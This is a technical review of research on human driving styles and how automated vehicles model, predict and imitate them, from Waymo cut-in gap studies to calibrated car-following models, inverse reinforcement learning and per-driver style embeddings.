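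Drivers who count on an automated car to be careful may take advantage of it. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) looked for this in 25,906 of Waymo's published recordings from highways and main roads. Each recording lasts about nine seconds and tracks the Waymo and the vehicles around it ten times per second.

A program searched the recordings for cars that changed lanes and ended up close in front of another vehicle. It found 706 cases in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human drivers. The researchers measured the gap between the rear of the car cutting in and the front of the car behind at the moment the first car entered the lane.

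| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The median gap in front of the Waymo is two metres shorter, a difference too large to be due to chance. But the two sets of gaps overlap heavily. If you pick one case from each group at random, the gap in front of the Waymo is shorter only about 57% of the time. The shortest gaps, under 5 metres, are less common in front of the Waymo.

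Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Some drivers may exploit the Waymo, knowing that it won't accelerate to keep them out. Others may have learned, perhaps without noticing, that it brakes smoothly and reliably, so a shorter gap seems safe. The researchers cite a field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps in front of a car they believed was automated, and a game-theoretic argument that if a car always yields, everyone else does best by taking the gap.

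They see the larger speed difference as a sign of exploitation, because drivers approach the Waymo at a higher "closing speed". This seems mistaken, because the car cutting in is already ahead, so if it is also faster, the gap is growing. A driver pulling away at 6.9 km/h needs less room than one pulling away at 3.8 km/h, which could explain part of the difference in gaps without exploitation. When the researchers compared only cases where the car behind was going at a similar speed, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres, but they did not also match the cases by speed advantage.

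The measurements are also inconsistent. For the Waymo cases, the median of the smallest distance during the lane change is 12.1 metres, but the median gap on entering the lane is 7.58 metres. The smallest distance over a period cannot be larger than the distance at one moment within it, so at least one of the measures is not what the paper describes. The way Waymo's cars drive also affects the result, as the researchers acknowledge, because a car that leaves a large gap ahead gives people space to move into.

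The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that people cut in differently in front of a Waymo, but weak evidence that they do so to exploit it. Its advice is that automated cars should plan for an extra 2 metres of margin when someone might cut in. It also raises the question of whether they should vary their behaviour slightly so that other drivers cannot count on them to yield.

For example, suppose a driver who pushes in saves 5 seconds if the automated car yields, but loses 20 seconds if it doesn't and the driver has to drop back. Pushing in always saves time if the car always yields. But if the car holds its place one time in five, the expected saving of 0.8 × 5 = 4 seconds equals the expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4 seconds, so pushing in no longer saves time on average.

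Random refusals to yield make an automated car harder to predict. It could instead refuse whenever it has priority and the other driver has time to stop. Neither policy deters someone determined to force their way in, since a safe car will still brake to avoid a collision.

### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

Waymo's early cars were extremely polite and waited if they reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). People in San Francisco noticed a change during 2025. In June, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that the cars had begun to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had almost cleared the road, as many human drivers do.

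Waymo confirmed that the change was deliberate. David Margines, its director of product management, defended it by saying that "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable". He also wanted passengers to reach their destinations faster. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", which it had needed to do to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He argued that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One of his examples was a delivery truck blocking the lane. A human driver would cross the double yellow line to get around it, and Waymo's cars now do so too.

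Only the argument from predictability is about whether other people understand the car. Margines said that company data showed the more human behaviours had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data. Teoh and colleagues report overall crash rates but do not compare the cars before and after the change, so their results can't show whether it made the cars safer.

Some of the behaviour Bindley describes would make a car harder to predict. One Waymo changed lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno stopped another after an illegal U-turn. Ludwick would not discuss individual incidents but said the software is designed to respect the rules of the road. These anecdotes do not show how often such things happen. Still, plenty of people fail to signal, and a car that copied them would be human-like but less predictable.

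Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian in the same article, crossed in front of a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he had passed it. Human drivers often do this, but he was "taken off guard" because he had got used to Waymo's old, cautious style. The move towards human driving made his prediction of what the car would do wrong.

### How much weight to give the other driver

An assertive car still has to decide when to give way, and its decision depends partly on what the other driver is likely to do. Social value orientation (SVO), a concept from social psychology, describes how much a person weighs someone else's reward against their own. It expresses this as an angle θ:

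utility = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × other's reward

At 0° a person considers only their own reward, at 45° they weigh both people's rewards equally, and at 90° they consider only the other person's. Someone with a negative angle is competitive and gains from the other's loss.

Suppose Ben is on the motorway and a car on the slip road wants to merge in front of him. If he eases off, he loses 2 seconds and the other driver loses nothing. If he holds his speed, he loses nothing and the other driver loses 6 seconds. If each lost second counts as a reward of −1, Ben's choice depends on his angle.

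| Ben's angle | Utility of easing off | Utility of holding speed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.985 × (−2) = −1.97 | 0.174 × (−6) = −1.04 | Hold speed |
| 45° | 0.707 × (−2) = −1.41 | 0.707 × (−6) = −4.24 | Ease off |

He changes his mind at about 18°, where the other driver's 6 seconds weigh as much as his own 2.

An automated car has to infer Ben's angle from how he drives. Wilko Schwarting, Alyssa Pierson and colleagues at MIT developed a method for this in 2019. They modelled a merge as a game in which each driver responds in the best way to what the other does. Their software estimated the angle that best fitted a driver's movements so far and used it to predict the next ones. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that including the angle reduced prediction errors by 25% in a test on 92 merges by human drivers. The researchers also found that merging drivers were more competitive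 than those already in the lane.

The 25% figure measures how much better the software predicts people. It is not evidence that people predict the automated car any better, although a car that can predict which drivers will let it in can merge with less hesitation.

Later research has built the angle into the automated car's own decisions. In *A Two-stage Based Social Preference Recognition in Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving System*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated 20 cars, gave each an angle between 0° and 90°, and trained a network to estimate the angles of the cars nearby. With these estimates, 81.8% of cars merged successfully, close to the 82.9% for cars told the true angles. The rate was 69.3% when cars used angles but did not know those of other cars, and 66.1% when every car was selfish. The estimates helped much less where the road narrowed to a bottleneck. There, 82.3%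 of cars succeeded with the estimates, compared with 80.3% when cars did not know each other's angles and 76.1% when every car was selfish.

This shows that knowing other drivers' preferences can help in a merge. But the other drivers were copies of the same software, each with a fixed angle. Also, 18% of merging attempts still ended in a crash, which in this experiment included leaving the road or straying from the route.

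Real drivers are less constant. *SocialTraj* (2025) re-estimates the angle from moment to moment, as in its example of a merge from the NGSIM recordings of I-80. Both drivers start near 0°. One stays slow and leaves space, while the other gains speed and merges, and the estimates for both rise towards 135°, which the paper describes as strong altruism. Taken literally, 135° means that a driver wants to be worse off, because the cosine is negative. The angle may help predict movements, but these values are hard to believe as descriptions of what the two drivers wanted.

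*SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticises the use of a single angle because it can't distinguish a selfish driver, who cares about their own welfare but not other people's, from a reckless one, who cares about neither. An angle gives the ratio between the two concerns but not their strength. The paper also argues that drivers rarely know one another's goals, so they can only be considerate about things they can infer, such as safety and comfort. For example, Ben can see that the other car is running out of slip road, but not that its driver is late for a flight.

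Estimating other drivers' styles can also make an automated car opportunistic. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) simulated an automated car merging from a slip road. The car estimated how aggressive the drivers on the main road were, then chose not to merge in front of an aggressive driver and merged ahead of a more conservative one further back. When all the drivers were aggressive, it kept slowing down until it could merge.

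The paper argues that such behaviour matches what human drivers expect and so makes the car more acceptable. Cautious drivers might disagree, because they would be held up repeatedly if every automated car looked for the person most likely to give way. Alhuraish and colleagues suspect that people take advantage of Waymo cars in the same way.

### One recognisable machine style

The alternative to human-like driving is a single machine style that people learn to recognise. Suppose 60% of human drivers give way at a certain type of merge and 40% do not. If a fleet of automated cars copies this mix, anyone who expects them to give way will be right 60% of the time. If every car in the fleet always gives way, anyone who knows how the fleet drives will be right every time. People who don't recognise the car but assume it will do what most drivers do will also be right every time.

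For other road users, it is therefore worse if automated cars copy the variety of human driving than if they consistently drive as most people do. Letting each passenger choose a driving style has the same drawback, because nobody outside the car can see the setting.

The example leaves out the clues that people give one another. Someone watching Ben can partly predict his choice, because he will probably slow down slightly before he lets a car in. An automated car can give clues like this without copying the differences between drivers. It can also give clearer clues than people do, for example by always indicating.

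The car-following studies support a consistent style, since people drive more steadily behind a steady car. They are weaker evidence about merges and crossings, where people have to guess whether a car will go or give way as well as how smoothly it will move. A consistent style is also a disadvantage in those situations if the car consistently gives way, because people learn to expect it.

People can predict a machine style of driving only if they can recognise the car and have seen it often enough to learn how it drives. A Waymo is easy to spot because of the sensors on its roof, but a private car in automated mode may look like any other. If each company has its own style, people have several to learn, and a software update can suddenly make what they have learned wrong, as Schreiber found. An unfamiliar or unmarked car is therefore easier to predict if it drives much as most people would.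 Its maker can still improve on human driving in ways that won't surprise anyone, such as holding a steadier speed.

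## How can a mathematical model represent many drivers instead of one?

Even a carmaker that gives all its cars one recognisable style has to test them among simulated drivers with different styles, and a car that adapts to its passenger needs a model of that passenger. Either way, the model has to represent both Anna, who follows one second behind the car ahead, and Ben, who follows two seconds behind. It also has to keep each driver's behaviour fairly consistent over time, so that if Anna follows at one second now, she still tends to do so ten minutes later.

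The most restrictive methods keep the intelligent driver model and vary its five parameters. Others describe drivers by what they care about, such as safety or speed, and calculate how they drive from those preferences. The most flexible methods use a neural network to learn how drivers differ. Flexible methods can capture more of these differences, but they need more data, and it is harder to tell what they have learned.

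### Fitting parameters to each driver

The direct approach is to fit the formula to one driver at a time, as Kujanpää and colleagues did with the NGSIM recordings. This works for someone with hours of varied driving on record. But traffic datasets contain only a minute or so of driving for most people, and a minute spent in a jam gives almost no information about how fast someone likes to drive on an empty road.

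Hierarchical calibration deals with short recordings by fitting all the drivers together. Each driver still has personal parameters, but the model assumes that they come from a single population distribution, which is estimated at the same time. The less data there is for a driver, the more the estimate is pulled toward the population average. Suppose headways in the population average 1.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.4, and Anna's recording suggests 0.7 seconds. If the recording is short and this figure has a standard error of 0.4 seconds, the recording and the population get equal weight, and the estimate is 1.1 seconds. If a longer recording reduces the standard error to 0.1 seconds, the estimate moves to 0.75.

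*Strengthening the Case for a Bayesian Approach to Car-following Model Calibration* (2019) compared this arrangement with two simpler ones, a single set of parameters for all drivers and a separate fit for each driver. Zhang and Sun made the same comparison in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022), using HighD, a dataset of drone recordings from German motorways. They picked ten cars and ten lorries that had each followed another vehicle for more than 50 seconds.

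They also compared two ways of treating a driver's departures from the formula. The usual way is to add fresh random noise at every step. But a person who brakes harder than the formula predicts will probably still be doing so half a second later. Zhang and Sun therefore built versions with memory, in which each departure resembles the ones just before it. Each version then simulated three seconds of driving, with these typical errors for one of the cars:

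| Parameters | Speed error, no memory | Speed error, memory | Gap error, no memory | Gap error, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set | 0.40 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Hierarchical | 0.24 m/s | 0.13 m/s | 0.35 m | 0.22 m |
| Separate fit | 0.21 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 0.35 m | 0.22 m |

Personal parameters cut the speed error by at least 40%, and adding memory alone cuts it by about as much. Once the model has memory, personal parameters do little to improve its prediction of the gap. But three-second simulations are too short to test following distance well, because each one starts from the real gap and a simulated driver with the wrong headway takes longer than three seconds to drift away from it. The comparison also favours the more flexible models, because they were calibrated partly on data from the same drivers.

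Hierarchical and separate fits performed about equally well, as expected for drivers with more than 50 seconds of recorded data. The hierarchical model should do better with shorter recordings. It is also more useful for simulators because its population distribution can generate any number of new drivers, while separate fits supply only the 20 recorded ones.

Some parameters remain uncertain whichever method researchers use. Desired speed is hard to estimate here because the recordings came from stop-and-go traffic, in which nobody reaches it. For the same car driver, the hierarchical and separate fits gave desired speeds from 56 to 107 km/h, but headways between 2.5 and 2.8 seconds. An engineer could use the headway estimate with some confidence but should ignore the desired speed.

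### Why the parameters must come as a set

Drawing a new driver's parameters separately loses any link between short headways and hard acceleration. Less obviously, it also loses the strong negative correlation between the standstill gap and the headway that appears in Zhang and Sun's fits.

Suppose a driver holds a gap of 17 metres at 10 metres per second. Ignoring the small effect of desired speed, a standstill gap of 2 metres and a headway of 1.5 seconds produce this gap (2 + 1.5 × 10 = 17), and so do 5 metres and 1.2 seconds (5 + 1.2 × 10 = 17). If the simulator draws the two values separately, it can combine 5 metres with 1.5 seconds, which gives 20 metres, or 2 metres with 1.2 seconds, which gives 14. Each value is plausible by itself, but neither combination matches the recorded driver. The simulator therefore has to draw all five parameters together, from a distribution that includes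 their correlations.

A simulated driver who keeps the same set of parameters for the whole trip will drive in a consistent style. Zhang and Sun simulated 50 minutes of traffic with 37 such vehicles on a ring road. Identical drivers with random noise produced a repeating pattern, while drivers with different parameters and memory produced irregular traffic. The irregular traffic looks more like a real road, but the comparison changed both parameters and memory at once, and the results were not compared with real traffic.

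Researchers have since extended the approach beyond car-following. *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers with Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation* (2026) applies it to steering within a lane and validates it with real control hardware connected to a simulated car.

### Switching parameters during a drive

Fixed parameters can't represent a driver who follows calmly for a minute and then starts tailgating. In *Human-like car-following modeling based on online driving style recognition*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2023) used k-means clustering to label each moment of driving, instead of each driver, as aggressive, moderate or conservative. Their software recognises the current style from the driver's recent behaviour and adapts the intelligent driver model to it. For example, if the style changes from moderate to aggressive, the desired headway might drop from 1.5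 to 0.9 seconds.

Ma and colleagues call the result a human-like IDM and report that it reproduces recorded driving well. The design suits a car that can observe its owner driving. A simulator has no owner to observe, so the software would have to recognise the driving style in its own output. A simulated driver that happened to start aggressively might then stay aggressive only because it started that way.

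*Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* (Zhang, Wu and Sun, 2025) presents a newer model in which a driver is always in one of a few "regimes", each with its own IDM parameters, and switches between them with certain probabilities. Nobody can observe the regime directly, so it is estimated from the driver's accelerations during calibration. A second hidden variable describes the traffic, which helps to distinguish a driver who slows down because the queue ahead has stopped from one who slows down out of caution.

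The model works in steps of a fifth of a second, and the probability of staying in a regime from one step to the next determines how long the regime lasts. A probability of 90% gives an average stay of 2 seconds, and 99% gives 20 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues calibrated the model on 100 pairs of vehicles from HighD. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the acceleration that the formula leaves unexplained.

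| Regime | Headway | Maximum acceleration | Comfortable braking | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single regime | 0.86 s | 0.14 m/s² | 1.33 m/s² | 0.40 m/s² |
| Cautious following | 1.60 s | 0.13 m/s² | 1.42 m/s² | 0.11 m/s² |
| Aggressive following | 0.44 s | 0.90 m/s² | 4.45 m/s² | 0.33 m/s² |
| Congested cruising | 3.09 s | 0.07 m/s² | 1.51 m/s² | 0.23 m/s² |
| Steady following | 0.90 s | 0.37 m/s² | 1.51 m/s² | 0.08 m/s² |
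| High-speed seeking | 0.71 s | 0.62 m/s² | 1.72 m/s² | 0.11 m/s² |

Five regimes fit the recordings much better than one, though some improvement was inevitable because extra parameters allow a closer fit. The model does worst on aggressive following, which a safety tester would most want it to get right. Most of the maximum accelerations are also far below 0.8 metres per second squared, the bottom of the range for real drivers. The average speed in the recordings was only about 20 km/h, and few drivers accelerate as hard in dense traffic as on an open road.

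The paper describes the regimes as "transient states, not fixed driver traits". All drivers share the same five regimes and the same switching probabilities, so Anna and Ben would behave alike over a long drive in the same traffic. The model represents how each driver's behavior varies but leaves out most of the differences between drivers, whereas drawing one fixed set of parameters per person does the reverse.

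A simulator can represent both lasting differences between drivers and variation within each driver by giving each one a personal average and a deviation from it that fades slowly. In the repeated car-following measurements from 2026, about three quarters of the variation was between drivers, and a driver's deviation had a correlation of 0.57 with their deviation five seconds later. If headways follow the same pattern and have an overall standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, drivers' personal averages would have a standard deviation of 0.43 seconds, and each driver would vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds. To reproduce the correlation, the simulator would carry over about 89% of the deviation from one second to the next and add a random change with a standard deviation of about 0.11 seconds. Anna's headway would sometimes rise to 1.3 seconds, but it would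 return to around 1.0.

Zhang and Sun concluded that such deviations disappear within about five seconds, which would make people steadier than this. But they cut the recordings into four-second pieces to save computing time and treated each piece as independent, so their calibration could not detect a deviation that lasted longer.

### Giving each style its own costs

The intelligent driver model determines how hard to brake behind a lorry but not whether to overtake it. For that, a model has to compare different moves. One way is to give each move a cost and let styles differ in how they weigh its parts:

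cost = w₁ × danger + w₂ × discomfort + w₃ × lost speed

Hang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, used penalties of this kind to model three driving styles. In their model, danger grows as gaps shrink and closing speeds rise, discomfort grows with acceleration, and lost speed is the difference between the car's speed and the speed the lane allows. For an aggressive driver, the weights are 10% for danger, 10% for discomfort and 80% for lost speed. In the same order, they are 50%, 30% and 20% for a normal driver, and 70%, 20% and 10% for a conservative one.

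Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow lorry, and another car is coming up in the left lane. Staying behind the lorry has a danger of 1, a discomfort of 1 and a lost speed of 8. Moving left has a discomfort of 2 and a lost speed of 1. Its danger is 2 if the other driver eases off and 6 if the other driver holds their speed. The total costs are then:

| Style | Stay behind the lorry | Move left, other driver eases off | Move left, other driver holds speed |
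|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 6.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Normal | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Conservative | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.7 |

In either case, the aggressive driver moves left and the conservative driver stays, although the road, the cars and the dangers are identical. The normal driver's best move depends on what the other driver does, and the other driver has costs too, which makes the situation a game in the mathematical sense.

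Hang and colleagues solved the game between two drivers in two ways. In a Nash equilibrium, neither driver can lower their own cost by changing only their own move. In a Stackelberg game, one driver, here the automated car, moves first and allows for how the other will respond. The weights in this model balance only the driver's own costs against one another, whereas social value orientation also weighs outcomes for others.

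In the first of two simulated tests of the model, a slow car was 50 metres ahead in the middle lane of three. The aggressive and normal cars moved left and the conservative car stayed, as they would in the table if the other driver eased off. In the second test, the automated car had to merge because its lane was ending. With the Nash solution, the aggressive car began its lane change after 2.2 seconds and the normal one after 5.0 seconds. The conservative car let the other car pass and began after 7.0 seconds. When the conservative car had the first move in the game, it slowed to 40 km/h before merging behind a car doing 77 km/h. Slowing that much is cautious towards the other car in the game but could endanger anyone further back, whom the game leaves out.

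The styles are clearly different, and fixed weights keep each car's style consistent. However, Hang and colleagues took the weights from earlier publications and used NGSIM recordings only to check that aggressive drivers go faster, accelerate harder and follow more closely. Their main comparison is between the two kinds of game. For the normal style, moving first lowered the three costs by 20% to 22% in the merge and by 27% to 34% on the three-lane road. These reductions show the advantage of anticipating the other driver, as measured by the model's own costs, but they don't measure how far the car's decisions are from a person's.

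The percentages also depend on the units. The cost includes the square of lost speed, so measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second would make that term 13 times as large, and a weight of 20% would then count for much more. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) avoids this by first scaling the costs to similar sizes. Its model also learns the weights from recorded driving at junctions without traffic lights. All drivers share four general weights, and each driver also has an individual weight, which is lower for more aggressive drivers. Fast vehicles mostly got low individual weights and slow ones high weights. However, this comparison uses only one second of past driving at a time, and a driver may be fast for a second just because the junction is empty.

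### Inferring the weights from recorded driving

In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights behind individual driving styles. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Huang, Wu and Lv developed a version for recorded motorway traffic.

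Their software takes a moment from a recording, generates a limited number of paths the driver could have taken, and calculates the features of each, such as speed and risk. A path's reward is a weighted sum of these features. In the model, drivers usually choose a path with a high reward, but not always the one with the highest. The probability of a path is proportional to e^(reward), or to e^(−cost) if costs are used instead of rewards.

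Suppose Ben stays behind the lorry when his only alternative is to move left in front of a driver who will slow down. The software starts by giving every factor a weight of one third. Staying then has a weighted total of 3.3 and moving left has 1.7. The model favours lower totals, so it gives moving left a probability of 84%. With these probabilities, the model's average danger is 1.8 and its average lost speed is 2.1, whereas Ben's choice had a danger of 1 and a lost speed of 8. The software therefore raises the weight on danger, lowers the weight on lost speed, and recalculates. It repeats this over all of Ben's recorded choices until the model's averages match his.

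The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. If all three starting weights were twice as large, the probability of moving left would be 97% instead of 84%. The larger the weights, the more consistently the driver does what suits them best.

Earlier methods, including the one from 2015, considered only the best path at each step of the learning. Huang and colleagues object that people's driving is often good enough but not the best possible. Their method allows for this by including a set of alternative paths. They also found that the results depend on predicting how other drivers would react. In the table above, for example, a normal driver who expects the other car to ease off moves left at a cost of 1.8. If the model wrongly assumes that the other car would have held its speed, the same move appears to have a cost of 3.8, and the software will infer that the driver cares little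 about danger.

Using NGSIM data, Huang and colleagues compared a separate reward for each driver with one reward for all. The personal rewards produced paths significantly closer to the ones people actually drove, and were only slightly less accurate in situations outside the training data. The shared reward is a better baseline than most studies of driving style offer, because it isolates the benefit of modeling each driver separately. But the recordings are so short that the rewards may describe how a person drove on that occasion more than how they usually drive. The method also assumes that the weights stay constant, which keeps a simulated driver's style consistent but rules out changes of mood.

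Engineers working on planning software had a more practical reason to use the method, which was to avoid tuning the weights by hand. *Driving with Style* (2019) reports that rewards learned from human driving did better than rewards tuned by experts. *Driving Style Encoder* (2019) then adapted the reward to the situation, so the model could represent a driver who is pushy in town and relaxed on the motorway.

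Later research has focused on groups of drivers and on scarce data. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) combines inverse reinforcement learning with scores for how cooperative drivers are, and reports a 4% to 15% improvement in the F1 score for recognising lane changes. This is evidence that accounting for differences between drivers helps predict their behaviour, though recognising a lane change is easier than reproducing one. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses places with too few recordings to learn how local people drive.

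*Human-like decision making for automated vehicles using driving style-guided inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) learns a reward for each style group. It first balances the amount of data across the groups so that common styles do not outweigh rare ones and pull the learned reward back towards the typical driver. With real hardware connected to a simulated car, the method scored 1.01 metres for human-likeness. If this is a distance from the human path, it is small compared with a lane about 3.5 metres wide. Working out how much the styles contributed would require the same figure for a single shared reward. The average computing time was 0.99 seconds, in which a car on a motorway travels about 30 metres. This may be fast enough to plan overtaking, but it is too slow to react to a car that cuts in.

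### Training a policy for each style

A reward by itself can only rank moves that another program proposes. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to train a policy, a rule that maps each situation directly to an action. Training takes place in a simulator, so the policy can learn from many more situations than the recordings contain, including those that follow its own mistakes.

*HAD-Gen* (2025) uses a separate reward for each driving style to generate traffic for testing automated cars. It groups recorded drivers into clusters by safety features, such as how closely they follow the car ahead, then applies inverse reinforcement learning to each cluster to infer that cluster's reward. The recordings therefore only have to show what each group of drivers cares about, not every situation the simulated drivers will meet.

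The reward must be chosen carefully, because a policy can exploit it in ways that no human driver would. Suppose pushing into a tight gap saves 5 seconds and causes a crash one time in a thousand. If the reward gives a point for each second saved and subtracts 10,000 points for a crash, pushing in loses 5 points on average, and the policy learns to wait. If an engineer makes the policy "aggressive" by lowering the penalty to 1,000 points, pushing in gains 4 points on average, and the policy learns to do it every time. Aggressive people also take such gaps, but few would accept a crash for every thousand merges. Learning the reward from recordings reduces this problem but does not remove it, because recordings rarely include a crash.

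A policy with a fixed reward keeps the same driving style throughout a simulation. But with one policy per cluster, every aggressive driver has the same style, so three clusters produce only three styles. A single policy can cover more styles if it receives the reward weights as inputs during training, because it then learns how to drive for many combinations of weights.

*Drive My Way* changes the weights on safety, efficiency and comfort according to the passenger's instructions and what is happening on the road. The researchers wrote nine instructions for each of 20 driving situations, covering three styles at three levels of directness, and experts reviewed the resulting rewards to make sure they remained safe. The car's style is meant to change, so the policy only has to maintain a consistent style until the next instruction.

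### Learning a style without labels

All these methods require somebody to decide in advance how drivers differ, whether in headway, regime or concern for comfort. A model with a hidden style variable learns these differences from the driving itself. Its first part, the encoder, condenses a sample of somebody's driving into a few numbers. Its second part uses those numbers and the current traffic to predict what that person will do next. Training adjusts both parts to make the predictions more accurate.

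Suppose Anna and Ben are both driving at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car at the same speed. Anna wants a headway of one second and Ben wants two. With typical values for the other IDM parameters, Anna accelerates at 0.3 metres per second squared and Ben brakes at 1.1. A network that receives only the speeds and the gap does best by predicting the average, a gentle braking of 0.4, which is wrong for both drivers. If the network also receives one number per driver, training can lower the error by setting a high number for Anna and a low one for Ben. The number then works like a headway setting, although headway was never specified in the network.

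The numbers can capture habits that researchers can't name or measure, but they will also capture anything else that helps the prediction. If all of Anna's recordings come from rush hour and all of Ben's from Sunday mornings, their numbers may reflect the traffic. They may also reflect the car, because a heavy van accelerates slowly whoever drives it. To rule this out, researchers need recordings of the same people in different conditions. NGSIM and HighD don't provide these because they consist of recordings of strangers passing a camera.

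Recent models of this kind aim to make finer distinctions than three labels allow. Liu and colleagues tested whether driving changes smoothly as the style moves along their continuous scale, and report that the results matched people's expectations in several typical road situations. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) learns a list of numbers for each user from that user's trajectories. It then checks whether drives in the same style get similar numbers and drives in different styles get different ones. It finds that the numbers closely agree with the real styles, apart from small deviations in some situations. Both belong to research that builds such numbers into the network that drives the car.

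Whether a simulated driver keeps the same style throughout a trip depends on how often the encoder runs. If it runs once, on a long sample of Anna's driving, and the simulator keeps the result, the simulated driver will have Anna's style for the whole trip. If it runs again every few seconds on the latest driving, a single hard brake behind a careless lorry driver can change the simulated driver's style to one unlike Anna's.

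## How can a self-driving neural network be given a particular person's style?

An end-to-end driving model has no setting for headway, so an engineer can't set Anna's to one second. But the engineer can give the network an extra input that describes her style, retrain part of the network on her driving, or add a language model that turns her requests into settings. Researchers have tried all three methods, mostly in simulators or on closed tracks.

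### Labels and sliders

The simplest extra input is a style label. Each training recording is labeled with a style such as "aggressive" or "conservative", the network learns how to drive for each label, and the user later picks one. This needs no data from the user, but the car has only as many styles as there are labels. The network may also make little use of the label. *Drive My Way* tested a label-based model like the one in StyleDrive, an earlier project on driving styles, and found that switching from conservative to aggressive raised the car's average speed by only 6%.

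Liu and colleagues replace the labels with a slider. Their network gives every action a style value V, and learns the values from pairs of actions by estimating how likely it is that the first is the more aggressive:

probability = e^(V₁) / (e^(V₁) + e^(V₂))

With values of 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the values until they match the comparisons, so a higher value should always mean more aggressive driving. The hidden variables in many other models lack this property because one number may mix several habits. A second part of the network captures variation unrelated to style, such as the steering needed to go around a roundabout.

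To save labour, a scoring rule rather than people determined which action in each comparison was more aggressive. The rule adds points for speed and accelerator use and, when another vehicle is within 20 metres, for closeness to it and for straying from the lane line. The slider therefore controls aggressiveness as the rule defines it. The rule has no term for the speed limit, so 100 km/h on an empty motorway scores higher than 50 km/h past a school. A single slider also cannot represent a driver who is sluggish but tailgates.

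### Retraining the last layers

The early layers of a driving network turn an image into a description of the scene, and the last layers turn that description into behaviour. Drivers see much the same scenes, so retraining only the last layers for each person may be enough.

Haselberger, Stuhr and colleagues used recordings from real roads to adapt a neural network to individual drivers. They trained the early layers on more than 16 hours of driving by one test driver, then froze them and adapted the remaining layers to five of the 62 people who had driven the route near Kempten. The model predicts only one habit, the car's distance from the middle of the lane.

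In one version, each driver gets a small network on top of the frozen layers. In the other, k-means clustering sorts the scenes into groups, and a table stores each driver's average position for every group. If Ben usually keeps 30 centimetres to the right when a lorry approaches on a narrow road, the table contains 30 centimetres for that kind of scene. The method predicted the drivers' positions significantly better than fixed styles such as always staying in the middle. This comparison may somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers cut the drives into three-second pieces and assigned them to training or testing at random. A test scene can therefore come from the same stretch of road as a training scene, a few seconds later.

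The small networks worked well at first, but training them on new drives overwrote what they had learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. After a week on the motorway, Ben's network might no longer reproduce how he drives in town. The table avoids this because a motorway drive changes only the entries for motorway scenes.

The table also has practical advantages for a carmaker. The training, which takes the most computing, happens once, at the factory, and the car only has to update some averages. Every car uses the same groups of scenes, so the maker can test them in advance and switch off adaptation in those where it would be risky. But the table needs recordings of Ben in each kind of scene, which can take months to collect.

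### Three numbers for each driver

A style embedding needs less data because all drivers share one network and only a short list of numbers differs between them. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) used three numbers per driver. Its network takes the speeds and distances of nearby cars, rather than camera images, and predicts the driver's speed, following distance and lane changes. Conventional controllers then carry out these choices within safety limits.

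The training data came from 30 people, who each drove for ten minutes in a motion simulator on a two-lane highway with light traffic. Four of them were professionals who also demonstrated aggressive and cautious driving. Each driver's three numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the shared network. Another part of the network is trained to recover the numbers from the predicted driving, which makes the main part less likely to learn to predict driving without using them.

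The drivers had also filled in a questionnaire about aggressive driving, with scores from 11 to 55, and one layer of the network learns to predict this score from the three numbers. That gives the space of styles a direction for aggression. Suppose the three numbers are a, b and c, and the layer learns

score = 25 + 10a + 5b

The score rises fastest when a increases twice as much as b. Adding 1.2 to a and 0.6 to b raises the score by 15 points, the step Schrum and colleagues used to make a driver's style more aggressive. Subtracting the same amounts makes the style more cautious. Changing c, or adding 1 to a while subtracting 2 from b, leaves the score unchanged but may alter other driving habits.

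The researchers then froze the network and recruited 24 new people, who drove the same highway so that the software could find their three numbers. Each person then rode in a copy of their own style, a more aggressive version, a more cautious version, and a version with the same aggression score but other habits changed. The copy matched people's speed with 93.6% accuracy, their headway with 80.2% and their number of lane changes with 81.0%. The aggressive version drove faster, changed lanes more often and merged back closer to the car it had overtaken. Passengers rated it as more aggressive than the copy, and they rated the cautious version as less aggressive.

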